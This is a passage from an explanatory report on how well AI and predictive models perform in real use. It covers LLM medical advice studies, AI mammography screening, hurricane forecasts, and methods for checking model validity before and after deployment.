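The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage. The first two rows are averages over the three models.

| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 95% |
| Model, at any point in a conversation with a participant | 69% |
| Participant's final answer | Less than 35% with every model |

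Participants without a language model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those using one. The two groups were about equally good at choosing an action. The models alone chose the right action 56% of the time, but participants using them did so less than 45% of the time.

The drop between the first two rows arose partly because participants left out information. Of the 30 conversations that researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information. The drop between the last two rows was larger, so many participants failed to use a correct suggestion they had received. Their failure is understandable, because the models named about two conditions per conversation and only a third were right. The advice was also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care while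 the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were almost unrelated to how well participants did. The researchers then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients got better results than the real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly related.

All three models date from spring 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also not ill. Someone with a real headache may describe it more fully than someone reading about one, or may be too distressed to describe it well.

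### Simulated cases

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that the company tested in a study published in *Science* in October. The system imitates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and debate which tests to order. *MAI-DxO de Microsoft* (Blanco, 2026) reports that it ran mainly on GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are much newer than the models in the Oxford study. Of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

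This is harder than an exam because the system has to decide what to ask and which medical tests to order. But a simulated case can include a clear answer to every question, whereas many of the Oxford participants didn't mention important symptoms. In that study, results with simulated patients were only weakly related to results with real ones, which is a reason for caution here too, although Microsoft's system is meant to work with doctors, who are better than the public at getting information from patients.

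The journal also chooses cases because they are unusual and instructive. Most people who visit a clinic have something common, or something that goes away without a diagnosis, so a doctor there must also avoid ordering tests for diseases that patients don't have. The emergency cases better represent ordinary practice, and the system's lead over physicians was smaller on them.

The choice of physicians also matters. Park (2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, relays an objection from TechCrunch that specialists or teams usually handle cases as hard as the journal's. The 83% and 36% therefore don't measure how the system compares with the care such patients would receive.

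Finally, the simulation didn't show what would happen to patients (EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026)). A correct diagnosis helps only if someone acts on it and a treatment exists. Microsoft has arranged with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to study real patients, though news reports differ on whether the study has begun.

Researchers at the same hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested an OpenAI model on the records of actual emergency patients, among other cases. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Real records are messier than cases prepared for a journal, so this is better evidence that such models can diagnose ordinary patients. But doctors had already treated these patients, so the model's answers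 could not affect their care.

### Breast cancer screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden did measure what happened to patients afterward. It enrolled about 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. For a randomly chosen half of the women, software first scored each mammogram for risk, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores. This reduced the number of readings by 44%. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

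Screening detects some cancers that would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screenings in women whose last mammogram seemed clear. Gommers and colleagues reported the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
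| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% less common to 18% more common. The trial met its goal of showing that AI would not raise the rate by 20% or more, but it doesn't prove that AI lowers the rate. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with a large increase in false alarms.

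Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so many of the additional cancers would not otherwise have come to light within two years. Some would probably have turned up at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. The percentage in the last row of the table can't distinguish these possibilities, because it rises with every extra cancer found at screening. The trial did not show whether fewer women die, which would take much longer to establish.

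Even so, this is strong evidence that the software can cut radiologists' reading by nearly half without more cancers being missed, within the margin the trial had set. The software is now about five years old, so the result doesn't depend on recent advances in AI.

### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model forecasts three days ahead as well, on average, as earlier models did two days ahead, and that the center ranks it among its best tools.

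A forecast for a future storm is a test that no one can contaminate, because the answer doesn't exist yet. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, by the meteorologist Michael Lowry, compares the DeepMind model with the center's official forecasts through September 6 of the 2026 season. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. The comparison covers only a few storms from part of one season, and the center's forecasters, who still make the official forecasts, could not know in advance which of their tools would do best.

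A more accurate path is not quite the goal either, because its value depends on whether officials order the right evacuations and whether people can leave. But an extra day of useful warning gives officials more time to decide and people more time to leave.

### What the successes have in common

In both cases, the target is close to the goal. Forecasters want to know where a storm will go, and the model predicts its path. Radiologists want to find cancer, and a biopsy can confirm whether a suspicious area is cancerous. The health algorithm, by contrast, predicted medical costs, although hospitals wanted to know about illness.

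People also eventually observe the outcome in nearly every case. A storm's path is visible within days whether or not the forecast was right. If radiologists miss a dangerous cancer, it will usually cause symptoms later, and a doctor will record it. Women with apparently clear mammograms therefore don't disappear from the data the way rejected loan applicants do. (A harmless cancer that nobody finds does stay hidden, which is why the trial's figures for extra cancers are harder to interpret than those for interval cancers.)

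These two features make mistakes easier to find and correct, but they don't guarantee success. Google's eye-screening system also had a target close to the goal, yet some patients still made unnecessary trips because of its early use in Thai clinics. The features aren't always necessary either, since a sepsis model with a poor target helped one Cleveland hospital treat patients faster. Two successes are also too few to show which of their shared features mattered. In both, for instance, specialists added the AI to a routine they already knew well.

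### Better models or better ways of working?

One could reply that the disappointing studies describe old models and that the gaps will shrink as models improve. Results in use have clearly improved. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects that AI agents complete at least as well as a paid professional did. The best agent completed 2.5% when the index was released, and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8% (Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). Better software around the models may account for part of the increase. METR's second trial also suggests that people work faster with AI, although some tasks are missing from its data.

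Results in real use can improve even as the gap between them and benchmark scores grows. If a benchmark score rises from 40% to 80% and the share of acceptable work rises from 20% to 50%, users are much better off, but the gap has widened from 20 points to 30. METR's study of code fixes found weak evidence of this. Scores based on maintainers' decisions rose about 10 points a year more slowly than scores on the automated tests. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4 points and could easily have been due to chance.

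The rival view is that the gaps come mostly from how people and AI systems work together. The Oxford study supports this view, because models that named a relevant condition 95% of the time had little room to improve on that measure. Bean and colleagues also cite two studies of doctors. Radiologists in one read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and physicians in the other diagnosed patients only slightly better with a language model. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it.

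Removing the doctor might work for a task like reading an X-ray, where the AI can get all the information directly. It wouldn't solve the problem in the Oxford study, where the patient still has to describe the symptoms and decide whether to follow the advice. A better model could help there by asking about missing symptoms and explaining which condition is most likely. The two views therefore partly overlap, because working well with people is partly an ability of the model.

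Existing trials suggest that both a better model and a better way of working with it can improve results in real use. METR's pilot held the task and the working time fixed and changed only the model, and people with the newer model worked faster. In Cleveland, involving pharmacists seems to have mattered more than the quality of the sepsis model. Neither study shows which kind of change would help more in another setting. A trial could test this by giving some people a newer model, some a better way of working with the old one, and some both.

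## How can validity be checked before and after deployment?

A randomized trial can show whether a model improves results, but only once the model is built and in use. Cheaper checks can find many of the problems a trial would reveal earlier, sometimes before anyone has trained a model.

### Questions to ask before building

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) proposes questions for people deciding whether to build a predictive model. Its main example is a child-abuse hotline like the one in Allegheny County.

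The team first checks the target variable. It imagines an oracle that can answer anything about the future, and writes down the question it would ask the oracle, such as whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. It then compares this question with the recorded outcomes. One candidate is another report to the hotline within six months. This is recorded for every child, but people sometimes report families where no harm has occurred, and they report poor families and families of color more readily. Another candidate is removal from the home within two years, but this has the problem of selective labels.

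Developers should next check that they can give a plausible reason why each input is related to the outcome. A model meant to predict criminality from photographs of faces fails this check. The connection can be indirect, as when race predicts deaths from COVID-19 partly because it affects access to health care.

The last questions are about how the people in the data differ from those the model will score. In one lending study that Coston and colleagues cite, differences in a model's performance between groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants.

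A team that includes people who know how the records are created can answer all of these questions without analyzing any data. The answers can reveal a mismatch but not its size, and a target that seems doubtful sometimes turns out to be reasonably valid. In Allegheny County, for example, children with a high predicted risk of removal from the home were also more likely to be treated at a hospital for an injury. Hotline workers don't decide who goes to the hospital, so this is good evidence that the score tracks harm to some degree.

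### The case against predicting

A team may also conclude that it should not predict at all. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that this should be the default for decisions about individuals based on machine learning predictions of their futures. Admitting college applicants by their predicted grades falls into this category, but admitting everyone above a fixed test score does not.

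The researchers chose eight consequential systems, including COMPAS and Impact Pro, and checked each for seven flaws:

1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
2. The target differs from the goal.
3. The training data differ from the setting in which people use the model.
4. Social outcomes are hard to predict.
5. Performance differs between groups in ways that a technical fix can't remove.
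6. People can't effectively contest decisions.
7. People change their behavior to get a better score.

Earlier sections gave examples of most of these. On the fourth, Wang and colleagues cite a finding that a simple two-input model predicted reoffending almost as well as COMPAS, which used 137 inputs. The seventh was one reason a proposal to give donated kidneys to the patients who would live longest after a transplant failed. Younger patients would have had priority, so someone with failing kidneys could have improved their chance of a transplant by letting their kidneys fail sooner.

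Wang and colleagues found some evidence of all seven flaws in each of the eight systems they examined, though for a life-insurance tool the evidence for every flaw was only partial or circumstantial. Because they looked at only eight systems, chosen for their serious consequences, their findings can't be used to estimate how common the flaws are elsewhere.

The argument does not depend on a theory of justice, because developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, and a system that is none of these lacks the justification they gave its users. Repairs tend to remove what made the systems attractive. For example, explaining each decision and hearing appeals takes staff time, which reduces the promised savings. Wang and colleagues therefore want developers to prove that a system avoids the flaws, instead of leaving critics to prove harm. Their suggested alternatives include simple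 published rules and partial lotteries, which choose at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

### What would make the decision instead?

An agency that rejects a model still has to decide whom to help. *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (Johnson and Zhang, 2022) argues that the model should be compared with the method it would replace, and that the drawbacks of existing category-based rules are understudied. These rules also use proxies. A household may have great needs but an income just above the poverty line, and an organized interest group may have won priority for its own members.

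Researchers have compared human judgment with statistical rules for about a century. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) summarizes two reviews of these comparisons.

| Review | Predictions compared | Rule better | About equal | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues, 2000 | 136 | 46% | 48% | under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006 | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

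Recht explains why rules have an advantage over people when both have the same information and the score is an average. Suppose 70 of 100 prisoners with identical records will keep to the terms of their parole. A rule that predicts success for all of them is right 70 times. A psychiatrist who has no further information and predicts success for 70 of them will be right about 58 times (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30). To beat the rule, the psychiatrist needs to know something that is missing from the records.

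This is a strong reply to the claim that prediction is too inaccurate to use, since the people making the decisions now are usually no more accurate, but it doesn't address the objection about targets. These studies compared both sides against recorded outcomes, so a rule that predicts arrests well would score higher even if arrests were a poor measure of crime. The evidence also doesn't show that the rule has to be complicated. In the 1920s a sociologist scored Illinois prisoners by adding up 21 yes-or-no factors, and predicted outcomes about as well as, or slightly better than, the more accurate of two prison psychiatrists. A fair comparison would include the current decision-makers, a simple rule and the proposed model, and judge all three by an outcome that none of them was meant to predict.

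Leaving the final decision to a person may remove some of the objections. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, found that reviewers' decisions did not depend systematically on which of two models' scores they saw. The arbitrary choice between models therefore didn't determine applicants' outcomes. But the experiment doesn't show that the reviewers would have caught a bad score, or that the models suited the task.

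### Testing whether a model predicts something forbidden

Once a model exists, developers can test its discriminant validity. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a model predicts its permitted outcomes better than a forbidden one, such as race. The test requires every outcome to be yes-or-no.

The test uses a *loss*, a number that is higher for worse predictions. With log loss, a model that gave a 90% chance to what actually happened has a loss of −ln(0.9) = 0.11, and one that gave it 60% has a loss of 0.51. A model passes if there is good evidence that

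average loss on the forbidden outcome > average loss on each permitted outcome.

With several permitted outcomes, the test has five steps:

1. Choose the permitted outcomes and the forbidden one before looking at any results.
2. Using separate data, rescale the model's scores for each outcome, so that they become the best available estimate of that outcome's probability.
3. Calculate each person's loss on every outcome.
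4. Rank the losses within each person, with 1 for the best-predicted outcome, and average the forbidden outcome's rank over everyone.
5. Shuffle the losses within each person many times. The model passes if an average rank as high as the real one appears in no more than 5% of the shuffles.

Developers who test several models or several forbidden outcomes need a stricter threshold, for the same reason as in searches for failing subgroups.

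Coston applied the test to a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. Adding either gender or race made four outcomes, so each would rank worst for 25% of students by chance. Gender ranked worst for 45.7% of students and best for 2.4%, so the model passed. Race, recorded as white or non-white, ranked best for 91%, so the model failed. A version trained to keep its scores from revealing race also failed.

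The results for race are harder to interpret than they look. The rescaling in step 2 doesn't remove differences in how common the outcomes are, though the paper presents it as a safeguard against them. Because 93% of students in these data are white, rescaling would turn a model's random scores into a 93% chance of being white for everyone, with an average loss of 0.25. The same scores would become a 50% chance of above-median grades, with an average loss of 0.69. A useless model would therefore seem to predict race much better than grades.

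The original model shows other evidence of a problem. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race but only 0.63 for first-year grades. The version trained to hide race could have failed largely because of the 93%.

A useless model can also pass. If 2% of patients have a disease and half have the forbidden trait, random scores have an average loss of 0.10 on the disease and 0.69 on the trait. Developers could avoid both errors by measuring how much lower each of the model's losses is than the loss for random scores.

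### Why a failed test is inconclusive

The test limits the chance of wrongly passing a model to 5%, but sets no limit on the chance of wrongly failing one. A sound model can fail because the sample is too small, so Coston recommends collecting more test data first. If the model still fails, developers should reconsider the target rather than adjust the model until it happens to pass.

Coston's test of the COMPAS scores shows another limit. It checked whether the scores predict rearrest within two years better than they predict being under 25 or being Black. They failed by a wide margin on age and narrowly on race, where the p-value was 0.0255 and the threshold was 0.025 because there were two tests. They would have passed at the usual 5% level if race had been the only test. But a pass would not have shown that rearrest is a good measure of crime, which is the main doubt about such scores.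 The data also left out defendants who stayed in jail.

### Comparing candidate labels

When the records contain several possible labels, developers can train a model on each and compare whom the models select, as Obermeyer's team did with costs and chronic conditions. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, offer a quicker method called AEquity. It trains an autoencoder, a model that learns to compress and reconstruct data, on growing samples from each group. It then estimates from the error curve how many examples each group requires. If two groups with the same label require very different numbers, the label may not mean the same thing for both.

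The researchers tested AEquity on 1,024 patients from the health-cost data, 3% of those available. Among patients labeled high-risk by total cost, the AEquity values for Black and white patients differed by 0.47. The scale is logarithmic, so one group required about 39% more examples than the other (2^0.47 = 1.39). With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was not distinguishable from zero. The researchers thus arrived at the same label as the original study with far less data.

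But a label could miss the same illnesses in both groups, and AEquity would then show little difference between them. A correct label could also produce a difference if the groups tend to have different diseases. Chronic conditions may themselves be a racially biased label, as an earlier section explained, but AEquity did not detect a bias here.

Another check that takes little work is to score cases whose answers are already clear. For measures built from text, *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with documents that experts agree are high, low or borderline on the construct.

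### Silent trials and local validation

In a silent trial, a model scores real cases as they arrive, but nobody who makes decisions sees the scores. The trial needs a working connection to live records and enough time for outcomes to appear. It can reveal inputs that arrive too late, units that have changed and more alerts than the staff could handle. The Cleveland hospital found through a silent trial that many of its sepsis alerts did not come before antibiotics.

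A silent trial also measures accuracy before the model can affect the outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without help. In a silent trial, its positive predictive value is 60%. Once nurses see the alerts and prevent half of these cases, only 30 of the 100 deteriorate. The model then appears much less accurate because its alerts helped prevent deterioration. A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the scores.

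The same data can be used for local validation, which checks accuracy, calibration and the cut-off for the people the model will score. A large development sample does not replace this check. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. But Wang and colleagues report that violent reoffending in some places that use the tool is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so its thresholds lead to too many detentions.

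Local validation can take a long time when the outcome is rare. Estimating a sensitivity of about 60% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 true cases. If 2% of patients have the condition, a hospital needs records of about 5,000 patients, and many more to check each patient group separately.

### Following up people the model did not flag

Organizations usually investigate the cases a model flags, so they learn about its false alarms but not about the cases it misses. They can learn about the missed cases by also investigating a random sample of the cases it doesn't flag.

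Suppose a fraud model flags 1,000 of 100,000 claims, and investigators find fraud in 400 of them. They also check 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged claims at random and find 5 frauds. Each of these randomly checked claims represents 99 unflagged claims, so the model probably missed about 495 frauds, and its sensitivity is about 400 ÷ 895, or 45%. Because the estimate of missed frauds is based on only five cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 26% to 71%. Checking 4,000 unflagged claims and finding 20 frauds would narrow the range to roughly 34% to 57%.

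This is easier to justify than approving loans at random, because the organization only has to look more closely at some cases. Its main weakness is that it relies on the investigators' judgment. If they regularly mistake honest errors for fraud, they will do so in both samples.

### Monitoring

A model's accuracy can fall after deployment, but the outcomes needed to measure it may take months or years to appear. Organizations therefore often monitor proxies, such as changes in the inputs or in the share of people flagged. These can raise false alarms or miss real failures. An advertising campaign might bring a bank younger applicants and set off an alarm, even though the model predicts their defaults correctly. If a recession doubled defaults among people whose records had not changed, the same monitoring might not detect it.

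*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine reported tests in live use. Most of the 45 were industry sources, mainly the websites of companies that sell such tools. One company claimed that over 4,000 teams use its product, which does not show that the product finds faults.

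Fifteen sources describe missing outcomes as a problem. Outcomes can arrive late, never arrive, or change when someone acts on a warning. Eight sources address this with substitutes such as users' behavior. Naveed and colleagues list the reliability of these substitutes as an open problem.

Once outcomes arrive, an organization can check how well its monitor detects falling accuracy. Suppose accuracy fell in 5 of the past 24 months, and the monitor raised an alarm in 6 months, only 2 of which were among those 5. Its sensitivity would be 40% and its positive predictive value 33%. Two years of data is too little for a precise estimate, but it would be enough to show that a month without an alarm doesn't prove the model still works.

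### Official requirements and checklists

Governments have made some of these checks compulsory, but mostly in general terms. Since 2019, Canada has required its government agencies to assess the impact of the algorithms they use. Coston and colleagues think a thorough assessment would probably have to consider validity, because an invalid algorithm can easily do harm. Britain's Data Ethics Framework includes questions for officials about historical and selection bias, but it did not address proxy outcomes when Coston and colleagues reviewed it in 2022.

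In the United States, the nondiscrimination rule for health care does not specify how hospitals should test whether a tool's target matches its purpose. The disclosure rule that would have helped them do so ends in December 2026.

Checklists are a common way to organize such questions. In *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) wrote 11 questions and applied them to four models that predict whether a patient will return to the hospital within 30 days. All four had a potentially worrying target, because a return to the hospital measures use of care rather than need for it. None of the validation studies they found had compared performance for Black and white patients. The checklist could therefore reveal important gaps using mostly published information.

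In that pilot, the researchers who wrote the questions also answered them, and no hospital made a decision based on the answers, so it is not evidence that checklists change what developers build or hospitals buy. Coston and colleagues warn that a list of yes-or-no questions can make release the default and reduce each concern to a box to tick. They prefer open questions, possibly with review by an independent board, but they had not tested their proposal with practitioners either. A direct test would randomly assign some projects to use a checklist and count how many teams in each group changed their target or decided not to build the model.
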